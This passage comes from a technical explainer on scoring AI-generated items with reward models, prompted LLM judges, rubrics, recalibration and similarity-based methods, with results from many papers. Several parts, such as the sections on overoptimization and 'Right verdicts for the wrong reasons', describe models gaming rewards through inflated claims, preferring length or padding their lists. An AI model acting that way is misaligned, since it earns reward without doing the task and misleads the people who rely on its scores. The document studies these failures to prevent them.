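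Much of this improvement did not depend on citation data. The researchers also trained the larger generator with the same 4-billion-weight judge before the judge had learned from citations. That version of the generator won 73.0 percent of its comparisons on the first test and 70.5 percent on the later papers, so the judge's citation training added 8.5 and 12.5 points. With 200 papers per test, chance could account for a good part of the smaller difference, but the win rate was higher with citation training on both tests.

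The larger generator also competed with the three models that served as judges, so each judge voted on comparisons that included its own ideas. The generator's average win rate rose from 30.3 percent before training to 54.2 percent after. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but won only 43.0 percent of its comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro.

No people rated the ideas, and nobody carried out the proposed studies. The citation predictor had learned from abstracts of finished papers, but SciThinker's abstracts describe work that has not been done, so the generator could win by claiming more than a real study would find. The three language models used as judges may favor such claims just as much. If they do, overoptimization could explain a high win rate, and a vote among the three would not reveal it.

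## Scoring generated items directly

A vote among language models can hide an error they all share, so at some point people have to read what the generator wrote. At 10 minutes each, one expert would need about 167 hours to rate 1,000 candidates, but about 3.3 hours to rate a shortlist of 20. A prompted judge can rate all 1,000 without an expert's time, though it makes its own mistakes. If a program can check the items, as with code that must pass tests or problems with known answers, running that program is usually better than any rating.

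### What a shortlist gains and what it misses

Direct rating avoids distribution shift because the experts read the same critiques that the team is choosing from. The ratings still contain error, so even after 167 hours, the top-rated critique's rating would probably be somewhat too high.

A reward model can save most of those hours. Suppose again that quality, scores and ratings follow normal distributions. The reward model's scores correlate 0.6 with true quality, and a single expert's ratings correlate 0.85, the estimated ceiling for LMCA. The table shows how much better the chosen critique would be than a random one, in standard deviations of true quality.

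| How the team chooses among 1,000 critiques | Expert hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| An expert rates 20 random critiques | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| The reward model picks one | 0 | 1.9 |
| The reward model shortlists 20 and an expert rates them | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| An expert rates all 1,000 | 167 | 2.8 |

The shortlist gives nearly the full gain in 2 percent of the time. The best critique has only about a 45 percent chance of being on the shortlist, but it usually includes others that are almost as good.

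A shortlist also limits the damage from some of the reward model's worst errors. For example, the scorer with a bug that gives 1 critique in 100 an enormous score would do so for about ten of 1,000 candidates, and one of those ten would almost certainly win an ordinary best-of-n. On a shortlist, they would fill about half the places, and the expert could discard them and choose among the rest.

The expert can't correct the opposite error, because underrated critiques never reach the shortlist. If the reward model marks down every objection that a term is undefined, the expert will see none of the good ones and have no reason to suspect a problem. The team can check for this by having the expert rate a random sample of rejected critiques. If 5 percent of the rejected critiques belonged on the shortlist, a sample of 5 would contain at least one of them 23 percent of the time, and a sample of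 20 would 64 percent of the time.

### Using the new ratings for training

The 20 new ratings are also useful training data because they cover critiques from the generator the team is using, including some that the reward model overrated. The team can retrain the model on these ratings, score the next batch and have the expert rate the critiques that score highest. This lets the expert correct the reward model without reading hundreds of weak critiques.

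The team also has to decide which items to label next. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison provides about the difference between two scores is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 if one item has a 90 percent chance of winning and about 0.01 if it has a 99 percent chance. An expert's judgment on an even pair therefore provides nearly three times as much information as a judgment on a 90 percent pair.

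But the team only has the reward model's estimate of *p*, which can be confidently wrong. A padded critique with a huge score looks like a certain winner, so a rule that selects only evenly matched pairs would never send it to the expert. It therefore makes sense to use part of the rating budget on the highest-scoring critiques and part on the uncertain ones. Critiques chosen in either way aren't representative of what the generator writes, so the team still needs a random sample for testing.

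### Ways to question a prompted judge

A prompted judge can rate one item on a scale, compare two items, or rank a whole list. Fifty critiques require 50 requests for individual ratings, 2,450 for comparisons of every pair in both orders, or one for a full ranking.

Small models are poor judges of responses. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested 13 models with at most 8 billion weights on 1,313 prompts from RewardBench 2, where the task is to find the best of four responses. On average, the models succeeded 17.3 percent of the time when rating each response, 19.7 percent when comparing pairs and 21.0 percent when ranking all four. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The models probably scored lower than that because of ties and unusable answers, not because they systematically favoured bad responses.

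The paper's alternative has the small model guess the instruction a response was written for, then scores the response by how many words the guess shares with the real instruction. This raised average accuracy to 34.5 percent. Most of the gain came from questions about whether a response stays on topic, where accuracy was 59.6 percent, compared with 27.9 percent on factual errors. The method would be little use for choosing among fifty critiques of one argument. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques, for example, would lead to much the same guess, even though one is worthless.

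Larger models do much better than small ones, and on LMCA the ranking of judges in 2025 broadly matched the models' general ability. Cooper and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, had the same error as random scores, 0.173. GPT-4.1's error was 0.127, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 0.090.

Asking a model to reason before it gives a verdict can also help. In *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts matched 52.3 percent of the preferences in a test set when it gave only a verdict, and 67.8 percent when it reasoned first and the researchers took a majority vote over 32 attempts. The vote may account for some of that gain.

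More reasoning doesn't always improve ratings. The judges in the 2025 LMCA tests already explained their ratings step by step. Giving them extra time to think beforehand lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and both differences are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspected that companies had trained this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code. A written explanation doesn't guarantee a correct judgment either. On the failed Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the premise describes what somebody believes, but still wrongly concluded that it smuggles in an "ought".

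### Ratings that change and bunch together

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how inconsistent prompted ratings are. They had 12 models rate the preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts, with ten ratings for each response. The most consistent models gave their own most common rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50 percent of the time.

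The ratings were also too generous. On a scale from 1 to 10, some of the best judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8. This leaves little room at the top, so many responses tie. A Llama model with 70 billion weights behaved as follows on pairs for which GPT-4 had supplied the preferences:

| Scale | Preferred response rated higher (%) | Tie (%) | Rejected response rated higher (%) |
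|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |

The wider scale reduced the tie rate by 15.4 percentage points, and about three quarters of those former ties became correct verdicts. More than a quarter of the pairs still tied. In best-of-n, this would leave a group of critiques tied at 8 or 9 out of 10, and the team would be choosing among them at random.

Much of the missing detail is in the probabilities the model assigns to each digit before writing one. A team can recover it by averaging the digits, weighted by these probabilities, as the conceptual reasoning judge does. Suppose a judge gives critique A a 30 percent chance of a 7, 50 percent of an 8 and 20 percent of a 9. For critique B, the chances are 40, 45 and 15 percent. Both critiques would most often get an 8, but their averages are 7.90 and 7.75. If the judge instead writes one digit for each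 critique, they tie about 38 percent of the time and are ranked in the wrong order about 26 percent of the time.

Calculating the average removes the sampling noise, while averaging several written ratings only reduces it. A single rating of critique A has a standard deviation of 0.7. The mean of ten ratings has a standard deviation of 0.22, which is still larger than the 0.15 gap between the two critiques. Neither method corrects a judge that rates A too highly.

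The calculation works best when the judge gives its rating immediately. If it reasons first, the probabilities of the digits depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so one has to repeat the whole process and average the results. Some companies don't reveal the probabilities, so *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* approximates those of Claude Opus 4.8 by asking it eight times for a rating from 0 to 99.

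Girrbach and colleagues compared this average with two other ways of reading a judge's internal signals. The first scores a response by the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether it is good. The second trains a small layer on the model's hidden state, which turns the judge into a simple reward model. On pairs of responses, the average and the "yes" probability matched written ratings from 1 to 10 or beat them by up to 5 points of accuracy. But the "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they correlated less well with human and GPT-4 ratings. The trained layer helped most with models whose digit probabilities were misleading.

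### Bias toward a position or a style

When a judge reads several items together, their order can affect the verdict. Wang and colleagues found severe position bias when small models ranked whole lists. In pairwise comparisons, the bias can outweigh every other factor, as it apparently did in Tong and colleagues' smallest untrained citation predictor.

Showing each pair in both orders can cancel a simple bias of this kind. Suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing the item shown first are

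(*q*₁ − *q*₂) + *b*

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the judge's opinions of the first and second item, and *b* is a bonus for coming first. If critique A is better by 0.4 and the bonus is 1, A wins 80 percent of the time when it comes first, but B wins 65 percent of the time when B does. Taking A's log-odds in both orders and averaging them gives (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4, so the bonus disappears and A has a 60 percent chance of winning. This costs twice as many requests, and it needs probabilities or repeated verdicts. A single verdict in each order would often just contradict itself.

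Bias toward a style is harder to cancel, because the style stays with the item. The untrained version of the conceptual reasoning judge, for example, overrated bad critiques more often when a language model had written them. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, as a prompted judge, chose the better chat response in 96.1 percent of the ordinary pairs in the first RewardBench but in only 67.2 percent of the pairs in RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style. The two benchmarks also use different questions, so style may not explain the whole gap.

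### Recalibrating a judge on human labels

A team with a small number of human ratings can correct a judge's scores without retraining the judge. The method in Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it also works with commercial models. It has three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible rating, either directly or by repeating the request.
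2. Turn these probabilities into one number, *z*, that can take any value.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the human ratings from *z* and from features such as length or tone.

The regression assumes that

*z* = β × human opinion + γ × feature

β is how strongly the judge reacts to what people value, and γ is how much the feature sways the judge beyond its effect on people. Solving for the human opinion gives (*z* − γ × feature)/β.

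Suppose the regression gives β = 2, and γ = 0.5 for every 100 words above the average length. Critique A has *z* = 3.0 and is 200 words longer than average, so its corrected score is (3.0 − 1.0)/2 = 1.0. Critique B has *z* = 2.6 and is of average length, so its corrected score is 2.6/2 = 1.3 and it now ranks above A.

The correction is made relative to people, who may value length themselves. If they do, removing all influence of length would make the judge agree with them less. The method also gives a margin of error for γ, so a team can test whether length influences the judge differently than it influences the team's experts.

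Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with six judges on two sets of human judgments, one of ratings and one of comparisons. It brought the judges' evaluations closer to the human ones, even with no features in the regression. Without features, however, the method can't improve a best-of-n choice, because with γ = 0 the corrected score is *z* divided by β, which leaves the order unchanged as long as β is positive. It does put the judge's ratings on the experts' scale, which matters for deciding whether the best critique is good enough. The top critique can change only if the regression includes a feature on which the judge and the experts differ.

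### Grading against a rubric

A possibly simpler fix is to tell the judge exactly what to look for. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 224 student answers to 14 problems from high-school mathematics exams. The judges received the problem, a reference solution and a rubric that awards points for each step, and had to analyse the student's steps before giving a mark. The table shows how often the mark differed from the expert's by at least 2 points. The last column is for 224 answers to the same problems written by language models imitating students.

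| Judge | Students' answers (%) | Models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7 | 43.4 |

A vague rubric can't explain these errors, because a second person who graded 50 of the students' answers gave the same mark as the expert on 82 percent and was never 2 points off. With only 50 answers, the true rate of 2-point disagreements could be as high as about 6 percent, but that is far below any judge's rate.

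Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had badly misgraded. In 26 cases the disagreement was about how many points to deduct for an error, often because the model gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20 it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in the remaining 18 it misjudged answers with skipped steps or unusual formats. The leniency about gaps is a bad sign for judging philosophical arguments, where a missing step alone can make the argument fail.

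All four judges did better on answers that models had written than on those students had written, which is good news for a team that wants to score generated items. The students' errors were more varied and harder for a language model to predict. Rewriting the answers in another style didn't close the gap.

This seems to conflict with the results on LMCA, where the untrained Qwen judge was worst at recognising bad critiques by language models. One possible reason is that a mathematics rubric lists the required steps, so confident prose can't make up for a missing one, whereas no rubric lists the steps of a good objection to a new argument. Prompted judges also helped select LMCA's critiques, which may contribute to the difference.

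### Training a judge to reason

A generative reward model starts as a prompted judge, which developers then train on human preferences. It reads an item or a pair of items and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This gives it an advantage over a model that only outputs a score, because it can work through an argument before judging it.

People rarely write down good reasoning for thousands of verdicts, because it takes much longer than giving ratings, so Mahan and colleagues had the model write its own. For each of 61,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B wrote several explanations with verdicts, and the researchers checked the verdicts against the recorded preferences. Training the model to imitate the explanations that led to correct verdicts did not improve its accuracy, which was 67.4 percent compared with 67.8 percent for the prompted model. Training it to prefer those explanations over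 ones that led to wrong verdicts raised accuracy to 73.9 percent, so the unsuccessful explanations were evidently an important part of the training.

In one example, the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The first answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the second lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The prompted judge repeatedly credited the longer list for being more comprehensive. The trained model identified the requirement for two species and chose the first answer.

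Reinforcement learning is now the more common way to train such models. The model writes a group of judgments of the same pair, and each judgment earns a reward, for example 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. An algorithm then makes a judgment more or less likely according to

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a right judgment scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a model that judges a pair correctly in six of eight attempts has an average score of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right judgment a training weight of +0.58 and each wrong one a weight of −1.73. If all eight are right, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that their model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts,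 and used 5,000 of them for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning in 2025 to train a generative reward model that rates responses instead of only comparing them. According to Graphcore Research's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a summary of the company's work, the model has 27 billion weights and builds on Google's Gemma 2. For each request, it writes principles for judging the responses, then uses those principles to critique them. It can repeat this up to 32 times, and a second reward model helps to combine the results. With repeated judgments, it outperformed strong public models on tests of reward models. Adding up 32 ratings from 1 to 10 also gives a finer scale, with 289 possible totals instead of the ten values of a single rating, so ties become much rarer.

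### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model can earn a reward for correct verdicts without reasoning correctly. If longer responses are usually better in the training pairs, it can pick the longer one and write a plausible explanation afterwards.

RightDiff, a method from Chen and colleagues, is designed to prevent this by having the model judge in fixed steps. The model first lists specific differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, while extra length usually isn't. The model then turns the material differences into a rubric for that pair, applies each criterion to both responses and gives its verdict.

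The training data came from a much larger model, which produced these steps one at a time. It had to write the rubric from the list of differences without seeing the responses, so it couldn't invent criteria to suit the response it already favoured. The researchers discarded every example in which its verdict disagreed with the original label. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights to imitate 50,000 of the examples, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

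reward = correct verdict (1 or 0) × share of reference differences found

Suppose the larger model's reference list has four important points. A judgment that reaches the right verdict and finds three of them scores 0.75, while any judgment with the wrong verdict scores 0. At most four of the judgment's points count, matching the length of the reference list. Without this limit, the model being trained learned to list 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

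The table compares different rewards for the 8-billion-parameter version. The last column shows how often the verdict was right but the reasons didn't match the reference list.

| Training | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Right verdict, other reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Then sum of the two rewards | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
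| Then product of the two rewards | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict improved the result on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style is more misleading, as expected if the model had learned shortcuts. The last column is weaker evidence because the full method directly rewards agreement with such lists and because language models wrote them. The 4.3-point gain on RM-Bench over the verdict-only version doesn't have this problem.

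A separate test on human comparisons from a successor of HelpSteer2 showed that asking a model for a list of differences is not enough by itself. A model that was only prompted to follow the same structure agreed with 68.2 percent of the human preferences, compared with 77.7 percent for the fully trained model.

### When prompting wins and when training wins

Chen and colleagues compared prompted judges, reward models that only output a score, and generative reward models on the same two benchmarks. These are some of the results:

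| Scorer | Type | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 86.7 | 72.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted judge | 84.2 | 61.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion weights | score only | 90.4 | 67.7 |
| JudgeLRM, 8 billion weights | generative | 82.2 | 74.4 |
| RightDiff, 8 billion weights | generative | 86.1 | 76.1 |

The paper concludes from the average of the two benchmarks that RightDiff surpasses all open reward models and the leading commercial judges. The table doesn't support so broad a claim, because its commercial judges date from 2024 and it leaves out strong reward models such as the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The 70-billion-parameter model of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which outputs only a score, reached 93.7 on RewardBench. The results do show that a small trained model can match a much more capable one from two years earlier, and that written reasoning helps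 most where style is misleading.

RightDiff also produced good training labels. Chen and colleagues used different scorers to choose between a generator's responses, then trained the generator on the choices. On AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following and corrects for response length, the generator's win rate was 36.2 percent before training. It rose to 42.5 percent with RightDiff's labels and 41.5 percent with a Skywork reward model's, but fell to 33.4 percent with an AI judge's. The Skywork model, which outputs only a score, was nearly as useful here as RightDiff, and it doesn't have to write hundreds of words for every pair.

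The advantage of a trained reward model over a prompted one depends heavily on how familiar the items are. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, the prompted model was 9 to 36 percent less accurate than a Bradley-Terry model on pairs like the training data. On unfamiliar pairs, their generative reward model was 10 to 45 percent more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model, but only 2 to 6 percent more accurate than the prompted one. Most of its advantage over the Bradley-Terry model on those pairs therefore came from abilities the language model had before it was trained on preferences. Similarly, Mule and colleagues' research forecaster lost its 16-point lead over GPT-5 on later ideas from other fields.

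Training a model to judge doesn't always make it a better judge. Girrbach and colleagues tested two published judges, Selene and Prometheus, which their developers had trained on many kinds of evaluation. Neither surpassed general models such as Llama and Phi-4 on the pairwise benchmarks, and Prometheus couldn't follow the instructions for the new scoring methods. Training helps most when the labels record something that a general model can't easily infer, such as which papers a field will cite or what a particular team of experts considers a strong objection.

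Claude Opus 4.8, when prompted, still judged philosophical critiques better than the much smaller trained Qwen model, but it cost more per critique. A team with 1,000 candidates could score them all with the Qwen model, then use Opus on the top hundred.

Epoch AI expresses LMCA results as the correlation with the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported that the highest-scoring models were still well below the estimated ceiling of 85 on this scale, which they loosely expected models to approach about a year later. Their index, which weights LMCA at 60 percent and two other tests at 20 percent each, put Claude Opus 5 first with 73.6 out of 100. Its LMCA score must therefore have been at least 56, which is what it would be if the model had scored 100 on both other tests.

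## Scoring by similarity to rated examples

Scoring by similarity assumes that a new critique is about as good as the rated ones it resembles. It relies on the experts' ratings and skips the reasoning, whereas a prompted judge can work through a critique without seeing any ratings. Similarity scoring needs no training and takes far less computation than prompting a large model. A new rating takes effect as soon as somebody adds it to the collection, and users can look up which rated critiques produced a score.

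### Averaging the nearest neighbours

The basic method is called *k-nearest neighbours*:

1. Run every rated critique through an embedding model, and store each embedding with its rating.
2. Embed the new critique with the same model.
3. Compute its similarity to each stored critique. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
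4. Keep the *k* most similar critiques and average their ratings, weighted by similarity.

With *k* = 3, the neighbours might look like this:

| Neighbour | Similarity | Rating | Similarity × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 1.01 and the similarities to 2.3, so the new critique scores 1.01/2.3 = 0.44. A plain average would give 0.40. With *k* = 1, the score would be 0.70, copied from a single rating along with any error in it. A larger *k* averages out such errors but includes critiques less similar to the new one.

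### Smooth versions

*Kernel regression* has no cut-off at *k*. It averages the ratings of all the stored critiques, with weights that fall off smoothly as the distance *d* between embeddings grows:

weight = e^(−*d*²/2*h*²)

The width *h* determines how much distant examples affect the score. If all embeddings have length 1, *d*² equals 2 − 2 × similarity, so the squared distances to A, B and C are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. With *h*² = 0.1, the weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02, and the score is 0.60 because A has most of the weight. With *h*² = 1, the weights are 0.90, 0.82 and 0.67, and the score is 0.43. A team can choose the width that best predicts held-out ratings.

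Kernel regression divides by the total weight, however small. If A were the only rated critique, every new text would therefore score 0.70, even one unrelated to A.

A *Gaussian process* avoids this by starting from an assumption about items it has no information on. It assumes that quality has an average *m* and a variance *v*, and that the qualities of two items have a correlation *c*, which is near 1 for close embeddings and near 0 for distant ones. Each rating then shifts the estimate. With a single rating *y*, whose error has variance *s*², the result for a new item is

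score = *m* + *vc*/(*v* + *s*²) × (*y* − *m*)

variance = *v* − (*vc*)²/(*v* + *s*²)

Suppose critiques average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, rating errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the one rated critique scored 0.9.

| Correlation with the rated critique | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

For items very different from the rated critique, the score returns to the average of 0.3 and the uncertainty returns to its starting value. The soup recipe would therefore score about 0.3, with high uncertainty to show that this is a guess.

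With many ratings, the formulas become

score = *m* + **k**ᵀ(**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹(**y** − *m*)

variance = *v* − **k**ᵀ(**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹**k**

where **k** lists the covariances between the new item and the rated ones, **K** holds those among the rated items, **I** is the identity matrix and **y** lists the ratings. Because **K** records which rated items resemble each other, ten paraphrases of one critique count for little more than a single critique. Kernel regression would count all ten in full.

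The formula for the variance does not include the ratings **y**, so the reported uncertainty depends on how close the rated items are to the item being scored, not on whether their ratings agree.

### Two critiques that begin alike

The two Aunt Dahlia critiques show why this matters. In the version Cooper and colleagues print, both open with the same 20 words, to the effect that the argument is valid but doesn't get from "is" to "ought". The failed critique then adds only eight words: "After all, Premise 1 already contains an 'ought'." The successful one explains that the second premise must mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

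All three experts gave both critiques 1 for centrality, 0 for dead weight, 1 for sticking to a single issue and at least 0.9 for clarity. Their ratings of the two differed substantially only on correctness, where they gave the failed critique 0 to 0.2 and the other 1.

Now suppose the generator writes two new critiques. One rewords the failed critique. The other copies it but replaces "Premise 1" with "Premise 2", making it a terse version of the successful objection. A general embedding model would probably place both very close to the failed critique and slightly further from the successful one. If the similarities are 0.98 and 0.85, and the experts' average overall ratings of the failed and successful critiques are 0.02 and 0.98, both new critiques score 0.47, or 0.02 with *k* = 1, so neither setting separates the sound critique from the worthless one.

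A Gaussian process does no better, and its uncertainty is misleading. Under the same assumptions, with a correlation of 0.95 between every two of these critiques, it gives each new one a score of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.11. But critiques like these are either excellent or worthless, so 0.48 is wrong for both. If the team fits the kernel width to the ratings, conflicting ratings of similar critiques will make the kernel narrower. This makes the method less misleading, but each rating then helps score fewer new critiques.

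Developers typically train general embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, which is useful for search. Most of the distance between two texts therefore comes from differences in topic and wording. That may be enough to tell a page of physics lessons from an advertisement. But fifty critiques of one argument share a topic, so much of the distance between them comes from wording. If none of the rated critiques concerns that argument, the fifty will share most of their neighbours and get nearly the same score.

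### Learning only from successes

In Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, the items are social media posts and the ratings come from readers' reactions. Their system, Walter, trains a small language model to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. A past post's engagement is 9 points per repost, 4 per reply and 1 per like. The system subtracts the average engagement of the same user's recent posts with links, usually the last five, so that famous users don't dominate. It then rescales the results so that the worst past post has a success of 0 and the best a success of 1. A new post earns

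reward = highest value of (similarity × success) over all past posts

If a new post has a similarity of 0.5 to the most successful post, which has a success of 1, and 0.8 to a post with a success of 0.6, the products of similarity and success are 0.50 and 0.48. The reward is the larger product, 0.50. Krishnan and Evans used the maximum instead of an average because they wanted to reward close resemblance to a single successful post.

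Under this rule, resembling a failure never lowers a post's reward. If the Aunt Dahlia ratings served as successes, the reworded failure would earn 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.83, even though its closest neighbour is worthless. The rescaling is also sensitive to outliers. If three past posts beat their users' averages by 0, 20 and 2,000 points, their successes are 0, 0.01 and 1, so the reward mostly measures resemblance to the one viral post.

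The evidence that the method works is thin. In the first training run, which lasted 347 steps, the posts were varied until about step 80. After step 100, all eight posts in each batch were identical, with just the article's title and a link. Equal rewards within a group give the training algorithm nothing to learn from, so the model kept producing identical posts. Krishnan and Evans added penalties for repetition, which at first outweighed the rewards and led the model to repeat its instructions. After they fixed this, the average rating for "engagement quality" on six test prompts rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5 in a 200-step run. They describe these results as preliminary, and plan to compare the method with other training methods and test how real readers react.

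Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose a similar score for industrial robots. A robot that learns from demonstrations already has a model that turns camera images into embeddings, and it has images of how successful attempts ended. After a new attempt, a program finds the *k* closest successful endings and computes

score = e^(−*d*/*τ*)

where *d* is the average squared distance to them and *τ* sets how quickly the score falls. With *τ* = 0.2, an average squared distance of 0.1 gives 0.61 and one of 0.4 gives 0.14. As in a Gaussian process, an unfamiliar result gets a low weight instead of a borrowed rating, but here the score itself falls towards zero.

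The paper only proposes to test this. Its one performance figure, 28 successes in 50 attempts at putting a small cube into a container, is for the existing robot, which learned by imitation alone. The planned tests include near misses, such as a cube that the gripper still holds above the container. In a single image, that may look much like success, so it is a visual counterpart of the Aunt Dahlia pair. To reduce the chance of scoring a near miss as a success, Schaffer and colleagues suggest using the lowest score over several frames or several cameras. They would also compare the basic method with a version that uses some labelled failures to set the threshold for success.

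### Correcting noisy neighbours

When the neighbours' ratings come from an unreliable source, averaging them passes their errors on to the new item. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to correct these errors in *LM-mixup*, where they train a model to merge several poor training examples for language models into one good example. Rating every draft with GPT-4o-mini during training would be slow, so they used it to rate about 100,000 texts from 0 to 5 in advance, and they estimate each draft's quality from its neighbours among those texts.

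The correction uses a table of probabilities *T*, where *T*ᵢⱼ is the chance that a text whose true rating is *i* receives the rating *j*. If *pᵢ* is the share of texts with true rating *i*, and *hⱼ* of the neighbours have the rating *j*, then

P(true rating is *i*) ∝ *pᵢ* × Πⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ^*hⱼ*

Suppose there are only two ratings, good and bad, and 20 percent of texts are truly good. The rater recognises 90 percent of the good texts but also calls 30 percent of the bad ones good. A draft has three neighbours, two labelled "good" and one labelled "bad", so a majority vote would rate the draft good. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.016 for good and 0.8 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.050 for bad, so the draft has only a 24 percent chance of being good.

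Nobody knows the true ratings, so Deng and colleagues estimate *T* from how often close neighbours have the same rating. This works if an item and its two nearest neighbours usually have the same true quality, because any disagreement between their ratings must then be error. The Aunt Dahlia critiques break this assumption, and the method would treat the experts' correct distinction as noise. It can also miss errors that neighbours share. If GPT-4o-mini overrates polished prose, polished texts that lie close together will all have high ratings, and the method will treat those ratings as accurate because they agree.

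The estimated quality made up half of the reward in training. The resulting 1.5-billion-weight model wrote examples rated 3.66 on average, compared with 3.28 when the same model had only learned to imitate good examples. GPT-4o-mini gave these ratings too, so they may be high for the same faults that the training reward favored.

In a second test, which doesn't depend on that rater, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples, half of them good originals and half merged from poor ones. The model averaged 61.5 on five benchmarks, compared with 57.9 when the second half consisted of unmerged poor examples and 57.7 with all 300,000 available examples. This result supports the merging, but we can't tell from it how much the neighbour-based score contributed.

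### Spreading labels over a graph

Unlike the methods so far, *label propagation* lets unrated items influence each other's scores. A program links similar items in a graph, then repeatedly sets each unrated item's score to the weighted average of its neighbours' scores until the scores stop changing. For example, in a chain of four items with equally strong links, where the first is rated 1 and the last is rated 0, the two unrated items between them settle at 2/3 and 1/3.

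*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed averages with a learned rule. The method is for training a language model by reinforcement learning when only a fifth of the training questions have known answers. Its graph contains questions, the model's written reasoning and its final answers. Each question is linked to the seven most similar questions and to the model's reasoning about it, which is linked in turn to the answers. A *graph neural network* updates each node's embedding with a learned combination of its neighbours' embeddings, then uses the result to predict whether an answer is correct.

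One of the paper's examples asks how many days 12 pints of juice last at 3 cups a day. The model had attempted each of the seven neighbouring questions eight times and got between zero and five attempts right, so the neighbours are little help in scoring its answers to the juice question. The network still scored the five correct answers between 0.58 and 0.77 and the three wrong ones below 0.05. It could separate them because it also uses the embeddings of the reasoning and the answers.

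The paper's plain nearest-neighbour method takes a majority vote among the most similar questions. As described, it gives every answer to a question the same label, so it can't help choose between candidates. It labelled 77.5 percent of answers correctly, compared with 83.8 percent for the graph network. The network's published precision and recall on validation data imply that only about 24 percent of answers were correct, so labelling every answer "wrong" would be right about 76 percent of the time, nearly as often as the nearest-neighbour method.

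The table shows how the trained language models did on ten benchmarks in mathematics, general questions and code, averaged over six runs.

| Rewards used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real rewards for a fifth of the questions, others left out | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Others from nearest neighbours | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| Others from label propagation | not tested | 76.0 |
| Others from the graph network | 68.1 | 77.0 |
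| Real rewards for all questions | 70.5 | 79.1 |

Simple similarity added almost nothing on the larger model, and the graph network added 1.3 points. The gain on the smaller model was larger, at 5.4 points, but most of it apparently didn't depend on the network's predictions being correct. When Luo and colleagues flipped each predicted reward with a probability of one half, making the predictions random, the average fell only to 67.1, which is still 4.4 points above leaving the questions out. They attribute this robustness to the real rewards for the other questions and to comparing answers in groups.

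Most of these tasks have checkable answers, unlike philosophical critiques. In a test on human preferences between chatbot responses, the graph network raised accuracy from 57.3 to 59.0 percent, compared with 63.0 percent when all the labels were real. The test had 450 pairs, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

### From similarity to a reward model

The graph network started from the same general embeddings as the nearest-neighbour vote, so much of its higher accuracy came from learning which differences matter. A simpler way to do this is to give each number in the embedding its own weight when computing distances:

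*d*² = *w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …

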